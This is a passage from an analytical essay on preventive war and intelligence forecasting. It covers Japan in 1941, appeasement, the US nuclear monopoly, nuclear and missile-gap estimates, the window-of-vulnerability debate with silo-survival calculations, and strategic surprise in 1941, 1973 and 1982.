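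Japan could have withdrawn from China, as the United States wanted, and this would probably have restored its oil supply. But the army refused to give up what it had conquered. Van Evera also reports that Japan's leaders doubted the Americans would keep an agreement once Japan was weaker, which is the commitment problem. They had also decided that if the United States refused their terms, this would prove it wanted to bring Japan to its knees. It is hard to say how much of the decision came from fear of decline and how much from wanting to keep an empire. Without the war in China, however, Japan would have faced no embargo and had much less reason to hurry.

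### Britain in 1936–39

When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, Britain and France could have responded with force. They were still ahead in many respects, but Germany was rearming quickly. Many people have since argued that a preventive war then would have been much less destructive than the one that began in 1939.

In a 2007 article, Norrin Ripsman and Levy explain Britain's appeasement of Germany as an attempt to delay war. Germany had started to rearm first, but Britain had begun to catch up, and its leaders expected it to be in a stronger position later. Levy calls this expectation that Germany's gains would be temporary the critical factor behind appeasement. If the expectation was correct, Britain had good reason to postpone a war.

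The British worried most about bombing. In 1937, official planners estimated that a 60-day German air offensive might kill 600,000 people. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the entire war. The estimate exaggerated both how many bombs Germany could drop and how many people each ton would kill. In September 1938, a senior German air force officer, Hellmuth Felmy, reported that Germany lacked the means for a decisive air war against Britain.

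Britain's forecast of its own defences was more accurate. During the Munich crisis that September, General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, advised that it would be better to fight in six to twelve months than at once. Only a few British squadrons had modern fighters then, but by the summer of 1940 more than forty did, working with a chain of radar stations. Britain exaggerated its exposure to air attack in 1938 but was right that it would be safer later.

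The delay helped much less on land. The Munich agreement and the occupation that followed deprived the allies of a Czechoslovak army of more than 30 divisions. Germany took that army's equipment, including tanks that it used against France in 1940. Levy notes that France most feared the growth of the German army, while Britain was preoccupied with the air threat. The two allies thus had different windows, and delay could improve Britain's position in the air while worsening their joint position on the ground.

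Hitler also thought that time favoured his opponents. Van Evera quotes him telling his generals in 1939 that Germany's favourable circumstances would be gone in two or three years. The two sides agreed about the trend but drew opposite conclusions from it. Buying time is therefore risky even when the estimates behind it are correct, because it gives the rival a reason to attack before its advantage is gone.

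But buying time may not be the whole explanation. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that in 1936 British and French leaders also feared that a preventive war would lack legitimacy at home and that even victory would leave an unstable order. Levy thinks this argument needs more evidence. Both explanations can be true, since a government that sees little chance of a lasting settlement has another reason to hope its position will improve.

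### The American nuclear monopoly

Before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Winston Churchill, Bertrand Russell and others thought the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to threaten or attack the Soviets while the monopoly lasted. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the US Defense Department's files, reports that the idea was never seriously considered.

The paper attributes this chiefly to a strong moral aversion to starting wars. It also cites the diplomat George Kennan, who thought Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler. If Kennan was right, the Americans could contain the Soviet Union without fighting it, and they had less to fear from a Soviet bomb. Bas and Coe's explanation was instead that American officials expected to have more time.

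The monopoly was also less useful than it sounds. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. These could have done terrible damage to Soviet cities but might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning much of western Europe. By the time the stockpile was large, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. A war between the two countries would have been the kind Lebow had in mind, in which the losses could deter leaders even if the odds were in their favour.

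The moral explanation fits the following years less well. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the administration disowned the speech. In 1953 a presidential study group, quoted by Van Evera, warned that time was working against the United States and called for a more aggressive strategy, despite a substantial risk of general war. Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war the next year. Public attitudes may have set a limit, but they did not stop officials from discussing preventive war. Levy notes research by Silverstone suggesting that American attitudes to preventive war have changed over time, which is a reason not to treat the aversion as fixed.

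American officials seem to have discussed preventive war against the Soviet Union more after the US nuclear monopoly ended than while the American advantage was greatest. That fits the view that leaders react more to feeling that they are declining than to the size of their lead. But the Korean War and the communist victory in China happened around the same time, and either could also have led officials to discuss preventive war more.

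### The wars that didn't happen

Van Evera finds preventive motives in most of the wars he surveys, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Even if this is correct, we can't know how often a belief in decline leads to war without also counting the rivalries in which leaders held that belief and kept the peace.

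The following invented figures show the problem. Each column describes a possible world with 1,200 rivalries and 30 wars.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalries in which leaders think time is against them | 400 | 800 |
| Wars among these | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| Other rivalries | 800 | 400 |
| Wars among these | 10 (1.25%) | 10 (2.5%) |

In both worlds, a historian who studies only the wars will find that leaders thought time was against them in 20 of the 30. But that belief makes war four times as likely in World A and makes no difference in World B. Even in World A, 95% of the leaders who held it did not go to war.

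The surviving evidence makes this problem worse. A war produces memoirs, official inquiries and trials, and the people responsible have every reason to say they had no choice. A government that considers an attack and drops the idea may leave only a few memos. The preventive motive will therefore probably look more common before wars than before periods of peace, even if leaders felt it equally often.

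Collecting cases of restraint has its own bias, because scholars who look for unused windows tend to find famous ones, such as the American nuclear monopoly, in which an attack would have led to enormous losses. These cases are weak evidence of what a state would do if it could remove a threat with few losses.

Counts of pre-emptive wars have a similar problem. Van Evera discusses a study by Dan Reiter, who found that only three of 67 wars since 1815 were pre-emptive and concluded that such wars "almost never happen". Van Evera replies that a cause of three major wars in 180 years deserves to be taken seriously. They can both be right, because Reiter's figure is the share of wars that were pre-emptive, and neither man estimates how often states that feared an imminent attack struck first.

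### Statistical and laboratory tests

The theory of preventive war concerns what leaders expect, but researchers can usually measure only the power states already have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) therefore built a statistical model to predict each state's future power, and used its predictions as a substitute for leaders' expectations. They then looked at pairs of states to see whether a state with better prospects was more likely to be the target of a war.

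Research comparing pairs of states has found that a state is more likely to start a war against the other when the other's expected chance of winning a future war rises. This is better evidence than a list of wars because it also includes pairs that stayed at peace. It suggests that shifts in power that an observer could have predicted do contribute to war, so false beliefs can't be the only cause.

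The test is much less informative about false windows because it uses a model's forecast instead of the leaders' own, and the two will differ when a government badly misjudges a rival. If German leaders overestimated Russia's future strength, for instance, the study would still use the model's figure for Russia, and the leaders' error would not appear in the data.

Measuring power is also difficult. Levy warns that standard indicators such as the size of armies, economies and populations miss sudden changes like the completion of the Trans-Siberian railway or the Iraqi nuclear programme. He also objects to combining military, economic and demographic strength in a single index, because Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 feared different kinds of decline. Such an index could show a stable balance between two rivals when one is about to gain a decisive weapon.

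In laboratory experiments published in 2015, the political scientist Kai Quek compared Fearon's two explanations for war, private information and the commitment problem. Shifts in power sharply raised the rate of conflict, while private information made no significant difference. Because an experimenter can decide which participants face a shift in power, these results are better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons of historical cases.

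The result about private information is harder to interpret. Failing to find a significant effect doesn't prove there is none, and the secrets in a laboratory game are simpler than those of governments. The two problems also overlap outside the laboratory, for example when a rival may be arming in secret.

Participants in an experiment also have much less to lose than a head of government. They risk a small payment, so the two restraints Lebow emphasised, the absolute losses from war and personal responsibility for starting one, are almost entirely missing. Quek's experiments probably measure how strongly the preventive motive works when little else restrains people. In real crises, the same shift in power would probably lead to war less often.

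## How are peak dates estimated, and how accurate have the estimates been?

Nagano told the emperor in 1941 that Japan's oil would last about two years, an estimate that came from dividing a known stock by a known rate of use. Estimating a rival's strength is harder, because the rival hides what it has and may change how fast it builds. Analysts usually start by counting what the rival has and estimating how fast it is adding more. They then estimate how well its weapons perform, look for the slowest step in any unfinished programme, and judge what the rival intends. To get a peak date, they must also forecast their own side's defences.

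### From evidence to a date

The simplest forecast adds expected production to the rival's current force. A rival with 50 missiles that builds 10 a month will have 410 in three years, but if it builds only 7 a month it will have 302. The effect of an error in the production rate grows every month, unlike that of an error in the starting count. Ships on a slipway and missile silos in open country are fairly easy to count, but production rates are harder to establish. Analysts who cannot see inside a factory tend to estimate how much it could produce. That gives an upper limit, which is a good forecast only if the rival intends to produce at full capacity.

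Performance is even harder to estimate, because a photograph of a missile doesn't show how accurate it is. Analysts have to infer accuracy from flight tests, intercepted signals and experience with their own weapons. Even the owner can be unsure, because it runs few tests, and foreign analysts observe those tests from much further away. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, report that the United States typically test-flew a new intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) 25 to 30 times around its first deployment, and then five to ten times a year.

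For a weapon that doesn't exist yet, the date depends on the slowest step. Suppose a country needs five years to mine enough uranium and three years to build a reactor, and can do both at once. The reactor must then run for a year to make plutonium. Designing the bomb takes three years and can be done during the other work. The bomb will be ready in six years, and designing it faster wouldn't change that. If the country finds uranium elsewhere and needs only two years to collect it, building the reactor becomes the slowest step and the bomb will be ready in four years.

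An analyst who misses such a short cut will expect the bomb too late. But one who assumes that each step will take its most likely time will usually expect the whole programme to finish too soon, because ordinary delays in any one step can hold it up. If three steps run side by side and each has an even chance of finishing within three years, the chance that all three do is only one in eight, assuming the delays are unrelated.

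These methods give, at best, the date when a rival could act. Whether it will try depends on its intent, for which there is usually much less evidence. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) argues that early Cold War analysts in the United States often filled the gap by assuming that Soviet leaders shared American preferences. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, nobody ever directly settled whether American policy should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, and intelligence officers sometimes chose for themselves, leaning towards the worst plausible case. A reader who mistakes such an estimate for a best guess will expect the danger too early, even if the analysts leaned that way on purpose.

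### Two atomic bombs

During the Second World War, Germany seemed the country most likely to build an atomic bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and Germany soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a plant in Norway that made heavy water, which some reactors need. Many Allied scientists knew the leading German physicists personally and assumed the Germans could do anything the Allies could, perhaps with a head start.

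But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project. The Allies kept worrying for more than two years. In November 1944 an American intelligence team entered newly captured Strasbourg and read the papers of physicists who had worked there. The papers indicated that Germany had not even built a working reactor.

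The historian Vince Houghton, whose book Jackson summarises in *Book Review Roundtable*, counts the German case as a success for American intelligence and the Soviet case as a failure. His explanation is that General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, had central control of the effort against Germany. That may have helped, but the Americans also had an army that could capture German laboratories. For most of the war they overestimated how close Germany was to a bomb, though they got the right answer in the end.

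American officials made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, expecting its first atomic bomb too late. Groves predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The intelligence agencies came much closer by forecasting a bomb in 1953, but in July 1949 they still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, most of a year before that date.

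The Americans had assumed uranium would be the slowest step because they believed the Soviet Union had little good ore. But Soviet troops had found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, later recalled that this had saved about a year. The Soviets also mined ore in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia. Spies inside the American project had given them the design of a working bomb, and by copying it closely they avoided many of the experiments the Americans had needed.

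The American estimate was right about Soviet intentions but wrong about the Soviet programme. The estimate for Germany was wrong in roughly the opposite way, since Germany had many of the necessary scientists and materials but never made the industrial effort. The two cases suggest that a single fact, such as a captured stock of uranium or a decision by an army office, can put a date out by several years. They don't suggest a general tendency to exaggerate or play down the threat.

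### How good are nuclear estimates in general?

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied a larger set of American estimates. An early version of their study, *Misunderestimation* (2006; final version 2014), reports that the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. Koch's *Weapons grade* cites a count Montgomery presented in 2010, which covered 16 countries that supposedly sought nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. The United States overestimated nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery thinks that existing policy often influenced the analysts' conclusions.

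Montgomery also thinks that analysts put too much weight on foreign help. Libya and Iraq received a great deal and still failed to build a bomb, and he compares the quality of parts bought secretly to that of second-hand cars. Buying machines may save little time if a country is held up mainly by a lack of people who can make them work. The Soviets, by contrast, had both the stolen design and an industry that could use it.

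Using government archives, Alex Bollfrass reached a very different result. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. He finds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and he considers the exaggerated estimates of Iraq's weapons in 2003 a rare exception.

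These findings conflict less than they seem to, because measured accuracy depends on what one counts. Suppose analysts issue 200 assessments. In 170, they correctly report that a country is not building a bomb. The other 30 concern active programmes, and the analysts get half of those wrong. They are right 92.5% of the time overall, but only half the time on the countries that matter most. Accuracy will look worse when counted by country than by assessment, because a country whose programme was badly misjudged gets as much weight as one that analysts judged correctly many times.

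This can explain much of the difference in the success rates, but not the disagreement about direction. Montgomery's list includes the 1940s and 1950s, which Bollfrass's ratio leaves out. The list also consists of countries that somebody thought were seeking a bomb, so it can include many exaggerated threats but few programmes that nobody noticed. And it is easier to show afterwards that a feared bomb never appeared than to discover that a country had got further than anyone thought and then stopped.

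Part of the record concerns states' intentions. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), Miller examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries wanted nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that the agencies that made them had learned from their early failures. This is encouraging, but analysts can learn this way only if the events they forecast happen often enough to reveal their mistakes, and nobody gets much practice at forecasting a rival's peak date.

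A single forecast can also be hard to score. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, describes a 1969 British report that said India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a nuclear device five years and four months after the report. The forecast was literally correct, but it would have given a minister little reason to expect the test. Later in 1969, the British also promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test and more for a full-scale underground one, but noted that India could prepare a mere demonstration quickly and in secret. No warning came before the 1974 test, which India called a peaceful explosion.

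The British had erred the other way in 1965, when they said that India could test a first device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. The study finds that analysts habitually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race, and that more information about intentions did not by itself make their assessments more accurate. Both this study and Bollfrass find that inspections and treaties helped more, partly because analysts could learn from the restrictions a government refused to accept.

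None of these percentages gives the average error in years, which a government would need to judge how far to trust a date. For long-range missiles, there are figures to compare.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts could see very little of Soviet missile factories and bases. The National Intelligence Estimates, which give the joint view of the American agencies, developed as follows:

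| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1958 to mid-1959 | up to 10 prototypes |
| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 |
| August 1958 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | 500 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 on launchers |
| September 1961 | the time of the estimate | 10–25 launchers |

In 1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers at its ICBM base at Plesetsk, plus the pads at its test range in Kazakhstan. By the end of that year the United States had dozens of ICBMs and about 80 missiles on submarines, so the missile gap was in America's favour. Even the corrected estimate of September 1961 was probably too high.

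The large figures for 1960 to 1962 were estimates of what Soviet industry could build. In public debate they became forecasts of what it would build, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed a huge launch pad, so Soviet leaders chose to build only a few and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, they deployed hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe.

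The correction came mainly from satellites, which began to return photographs in August 1960 and over the next year covered enough of the likely missile sites to rule out a large force. Most corrections of this kind have been slower. This one depended on the photographs because four years of argument over the older evidence had not settled the question.

A few years later, American leaders made the opposite error. In April 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said publicly that the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were no longer trying to compete. By 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,254 ICBMs, not counting its oldest types, according to archival figures in Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The United States had stopped at 1,054. McNamara was judging Soviet intent, as the Americans had in the late 1950s when they expected the Soviets to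 build as many missiles as they could. Satellites couldn't photograph a decision that the Soviet government had not yet carried out.

### The window of vulnerability

By the 1970s American analysts could count Soviet silos well, and they argued instead about what the missiles inside could do. In 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. By 1978–79 it had almost 500 of them, carrying more than 3,000 warheads. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos. Attacking each with two warheads would take 2,000 warheads, which 200 missiles could carry at ten apiece. On paper, a small part of the Soviet force could destroy nearly all American ICBMs.

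Supporters of new American missiles put the window of vulnerability between the early 1980s, when they expected the Soviet Union to have enough accurate ICBMs to destroy the American silos, and the mid to late 1980s, when the new missiles would be ready. They feared an attack, but they also argued that the Soviet Union might push harder in a crisis if both sides thought it could destroy the silos.

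Estimates of when Soviet missiles could destroy silos depended on the missiles' accuracy, usually measured by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. In 1974 American analysts estimated that the new Soviet missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres at best and that the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might achieve 280 metres. They concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not have a significant ability to destroy silos until the mid to late 1980s.

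Critics thought this too complacent, and in 1976 the CIA agreed to let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess the intelligence. Von Hippel (2024) writes in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* that the panel erred towards the worst case on missile accuracy and that later CIA estimates followed it. The official accuracy estimate for existing missiles became about 400 metres. Podvig points out that this change was not large in itself but mattered because of what came next.

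In October 1977 the Soviet Union started testing improved versions of its missiles. American analysts had not expected the next generation for several years, and they apparently mistook these tests for its early arrival. They therefore estimated the improved missiles' circular error probable (CEP) at 220 to 280 metres. Better accuracy was one of the main aims of the tests, but the missiles were modest upgrades of the existing ones.

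Podvig was able to compare these estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee:

| Soviet missiles | American estimate of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First with separately aimed warheads, from 1974 | 470 m, later about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–400 m |

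Even the 1974 estimate had overrated the Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union decided to develop silo-based missiles with a CEP of 220 metres only in 1983 and did not deploy them until 1988. The analysts' original forecast of the mid to late 1980s was therefore much closer than the revised one. American intelligence corrected part of the error in 1985, when it raised its estimate of the CEP of the SS-19, one of the main missiles, from about 220 metres to about 390.

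### What 150 metres of accuracy is worth

A difference of 150 metres may sound small for a weapon that flies 10,000 kilometres, but it decides whether most of the silos survive. Bunn and Tsipis estimate that a half-megaton warhead must explode within about 300 metres of a Minuteman silo to destroy it. If R is this lethal radius and warheads scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

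K = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

When R equals the CEP, K is 50% by definition. If R is 300 metres, K is about 72% at a CEP of 220 metres and about 37% at a CEP of 370 metres.

A silo survives an attack by two independent warheads only if both fail, so its chance of surviving is (1 − K)². If some missiles malfunction and r is the fraction that work, the chance becomes (1 − rK)². (This treats the two warheads' failures as unrelated, so they should come from different missiles.) For 1,000 silos the results are roughly as follows:

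| CEP | Silos left if every missile works | Silos left if 85% work | Silos left if 75% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | 75 | 150 | 210 |
| 280 m | 205 | 285 | 345 |
| 370 m | 400 | 475 | 525 |
| 470 m | 570 | 625 | 665 |

If every warhead works, increasing the CEP from 220 to 370 metres leaves more than five times as many silos intact. The effect is this large because the formula squares the ratio of the lethal radius, R, to the CEP. R grows only with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so halving the CEP is as effective against a silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Analysts could be right about the number of missiles, the number of warheads and their explosive power, and still badly misjudge how many silos would survive because they had the wrong CEP.

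In 1981 the official American estimate was that a well-executed Soviet attack could destroy 75 to 80% of the Minuteman silos, and that this share would rise to about 90% by the mid-1980s. Podvig recalculated the threat year by year, using the Soviet accuracy figures, the actual Soviet force and a reliability of 85%. He found that the Soviet Union did not reach the capability American intelligence had reported in 1981 until 1991, the year it dissolved, and then only barely.

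Podvig's model is simple, but it reproduces the official results when he uses the official figures for accuracy and explosive power, so the disagreement comes from those figures, not the method. The Soviet figures have weaknesses too, since they come largely from one official's papers and Podvig had to convert them from a Soviet measure of maximum error. The Soviets also tested the missiles over about 6,300 kilometres, while a real attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. The longer flight would probably have made the missiles less accurate, which strengthens his conclusion.

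Podvig says that the window did not exist and that the Soviet force could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman missiles. The second claim looks a little too strong. By the simple calculation above, missiles with an accuracy of 370 metres and 85% reliability would have destroyed slightly more than half the silos. But an attack that left about 475 working ICBMs would hardly have disarmed the United States, so there was still no real window of vulnerability.

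Bunn and Tsipis had reached a similar conclusion in 1983 without any Soviet records. They accepted a CEP of 250 metres, which overstated the missiles' accuracy, and asked how sure an attacker could be of the result. If each warhead's error were independent and the missiles were perfectly reliable, about 136 silos would survive an attack with 2,000 warheads, and chance would rarely change that by more than 20 or so. But a mistake in the model of the earth's gravity, or unexpected winds over a missile field, can push many warheads off target in the same direction. If such problems made the missiles perform as though their CEP were 350 metres, about 360 silos would survive. Early explosions could also destroy warheads arriving later. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not reasonably count on destroying much more than half of the American ICBMs.

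The official calculations seemed so alarming partly because American officials usually presented Congress and the public with a cautious defender's estimate. A cautious defender who is unsure how accurate a rival's missiles are assumes that they are accurate, while a cautious attacker has to assume that its own missiles may not be. The defender's estimate is sensible for deciding how many missiles to build, but it is a poor guide to whether the other side will dare to attack.

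### Soviet silos and Soviet plans

American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. They thought the silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch, and in some cases 15,000 to 25,000. According to Soviet records, the strongest could withstand 1,500, and in 1979 about 40% could withstand no more than 150. Estimates from 1978 suggested that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Podvig puts the number at about 300 in 1979 and says it fell afterwards as American missiles improved.

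Many analysts compared what each side would have left after a first strike. They overestimated the damage that Soviet missiles could do and underestimated the damage that American missiles could do, and both errors made the American window of vulnerability look larger. Von Hippel argues that the United States later created a real window of vulnerability for Soviet silos when it deployed the more accurate MX missile in 1986 and the submarine-based Trident II in 1990. The Soviet Union responded by putting many of its ICBMs on mobile launchers.

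The forecasts of warhead numbers varied in accuracy. In 1974, projections for the mid-1980s ranged from 7,000 to 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads. Projections made between 1975 and 1979 ranged from 6,500 to 9,000. In 1981–82, American analysts predicted about 10,000 by 1988, assuming that the Soviet Union would ignore the limits in the SALT II arms control treaty. Soviet planners had decided around 1970 to reach 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s and stay there. Multiplying the number of missiles of each type in Podvig's table for 1988 by the warheads each carried gives about 6,500. The forecast made closest to the date was about 50% too high, while the low ends of the earlier ranges were nearly right. By 1981 the analysts had watched the force grow for years and expected it to keep growing, but it was about to level off.

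Official estimates in the late 1970s also treated the growth as evidence that the Soviet Union aimed to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. Podvig finds little support for this in the documents. The Soviet programme put most of its effort into surviving an attack and striking back, with stronger silos, mobile missiles, early-warning radars and electronics that could withstand radiation. Soviet engineers were developing a warhead that could steer itself to its target and would have been ideal for destroying silos, but they shelved it in 1980.

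This is good evidence, though it doesn't rule out all interest in striking first. The engineers resumed work on a guided warhead in 1984 and flew one in 1990, although the Soviet Union never deployed it. Stronger silos are also useful both to a state that plans to attack and to one that expects to be attacked. But in interviews after the Cold War, Soviet officers who had worked on war planning denied that they had sought the ability to win by striking first. Their denials and the poor accuracy of the missiles make it unlikely that Soviet leaders saw a window of opportunity in the early 1980s.

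### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 President Reagan asked a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser, what to do about American ICBMs. The government had been looking for a way to protect the new MX missile for years. Von Hippel recalls one plan to move 200 of them among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads, but Nevada and Utah, the states chosen for it, objected.

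The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), unaware that the accuracy estimates were wrong, reported that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American ICBM silos with only part of its force. It still decided that this did not justify building new kinds of silos or missile defences at once, because the ICBMs were only one part of the American deterrent. The United States had about 2,150 warheads on ICBMs, but it also had more than 300 bombers and about 5,000 warheads on submarines, which the Soviet Union had no good way of finding at sea.

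The commission also argued that the bombers and the ICBMs protected each other, because the Soviet Union could not catch both by surprise. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast could hit American bomber bases within minutes, but Soviet ICBMs needed about half an hour to reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles at once, the bomber bases would be hit first, and the United States would then have more than a quarter of an hour to fire its ICBMs before the silos came under attack. If the Soviet Union delayed the submarine missiles so that both arrived together, the United States would detect the ICBMs in flight and most of the bombers on alert would escape.

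This argument would have held even if the Soviet missiles had been as accurate as American analysts believed. People who worried about the window had measured how vulnerable the silos were and assumed the whole country was equally vulnerable. Losing nearly every ICBM would have been a disaster, but the United States could still have destroyed the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders had no reason to think otherwise.

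The commission still saw some danger, because it thought Soviet leaders might take more risks in a crisis if they could threaten American silos and the United States could not threaten theirs. To take those risks, they would have needed a good deal of confidence in their missiles, and their own test results gave them little reason for it. A bluff might still have worked if the Americans had believed the threat.

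The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in the existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had been the main argument for basing the MX elsewhere. The United States eventually deployed 50 there. For the longer term, the commission wanted a smaller, single-warhead missile, possibly on a mobile launcher, because it expected missile accuracy to keep improving and doubted that fixed silos would remain reasonably safe beyond the end of the century.

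## Why do rivals move at times their targets had ruled out?

American analysts overrated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the late 1970s, but a government can also judge a rival's forces correctly and still be wrong about when it will attack. Writers on intelligence call an attack a strategic surprise when it comes at a time, in a place or by a method that the target's leaders had not prepared for. The target often has plenty of evidence beforehand, but its leaders have decided that the rival will not move until something else happens. They watch for that event and pay too little attention to the rival's reasons for hurrying.

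| Target | What it thought had to happen first | When it expected the danger | Date of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Germany would defeat Britain or make peace with it | 1942 or later | 22 June 1941 |
| Israel | Egypt would acquire long-range aircraft and missiles | About 1975 or later | 6 October 1973 |
| Britain | Talks over the Falklands would break down, and Argentina would try economic and diplomatic pressure | Second half of 1982 at the earliest | 2 April 1982 |

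Analysts understandably look for such conditions, since aircraft deliveries and diplomatic talks are much easier to follow than a decision to attack. Only a few people may know of that decision, and they can change the date overnight. All three conditions also rested on real evidence.

### Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941

Stalin expected Germany to finish its war with Britain before it turned east. This was sensible, because Germany had lost the First World War after fighting on two fronts, and it was buying Soviet grain and oil that it would lose by attacking. On 20 March 1941 the head of Soviet military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, reported several alleged German plans to invade between mid-May and mid-June. But he concluded that Germany would most probably attack after it had beaten Britain or made peace with it, and he dismissed talk of a war that spring as disinformation from the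 British, or perhaps the Germans.

The unfinished war with Britain, which Stalin took as a reason for Germany to wait, was one of Hitler's reasons to attack the Soviet Union. In July 1940 Hitler told his commanders that Britain was holding out in the hope of Russian and American help, so defeating Russia would help to end the war in the west. That December he ordered the armed forces to prepare to crush the Soviet Union even before the war with Britain was over, and to be ready by 15 May 1941. He also thought he had little time. He expected the United States to be able to intervene from 1942, and he argued that the Red Army was badly led and equipped but might improve.

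By June about three million German soldiers were near the border, and Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo were reporting that an attack was close. The Germans spread the story that the troops were there to prepare for an invasion of Britain while out of range of British bombers. They also encouraged rumours that Germany was about to present demands. Stalin seems to have expected an ultimatum, which would have given him time to negotiate. He distrusted British warnings because Britain stood to gain from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. He also refused his generals' requests to mobilise because he feared provoking Germany. He allowed a limited alert late on 21 June, but many units had not received the order when the attack began a few hours later.

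Hitler had postponed the invasion of the Soviet Union from May to June 1941. Informants who had correctly reported the May date therefore seemed to have been wrong, which made the next report easier to doubt.

### Egypt and Israel, 1973

Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a major war until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli air bases and missiles that could threaten Israeli cities. It also believed that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called these beliefs "the conception". They came partly from Egyptian documents passed to Israel by Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Nasser. They probably matched Egyptian thinking in 1971 and early 1972.

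But President Anwar Sadat changed his aim. The Soviet Union was not giving him the aircraft he wanted. It was also improving relations with the United States, and both superpowers seemed content to leave Israel in the Sinai peninsula. Egypt could hardly afford to keep its huge army waiting. In October 1972 Sadat told his generals to prepare to fight with the weapons they had, and he dismissed his war minister, who had objected.

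Egypt's new plan was to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land a few miles deep, to force the superpowers to take up the dispute. Egypt didn't need to destroy the Israeli air force on the ground for this, because anti-aircraft missiles near the canal could protect the strip. Israeli analysts were still watching for the aircraft that Egypt would need to win a much larger war. They were right that Egypt couldn't win such a war without them. On 14 October, a week into the fighting, Egyptian tanks advanced beyond their missile cover, and Egypt lost around 250 of them in a day.

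In the last days before the war, the Israelis could find a harmless explanation for most of what they saw. Egypt was massing troops at the canal, but it had announced an exercise there, and it had called up and released reservists many times that year. Syria was also building up its forces, but Israel had shot down twelve Syrian aircraft on 13 September, so the Syrians might have been preparing for another clash. Analysts had more trouble explaining why the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries on 4 October, but the next day they still rated the chance of war as low.

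That night, Marwan told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that war would start the next day around sunset. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon. Israel depended on reservists and needed roughly two days to mobilise them, so even this warning, from one of its best sources, came much too late.

### Argentina and Britain, 1982

Britain and Argentina had been discussing the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas, since the 1960s. Britain would not hand them over against the wishes of the islanders, who wanted to remain British. Early in 1982, according to the official inquiry into the invasion, the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), British officials thought Argentina would do nothing drastic until the talks broke down. They expected it then to withdraw the air service and other supplies it provided to the islands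 and to campaign at the United Nations. They did not expect any action, let alone an invasion, before the second half of the year.

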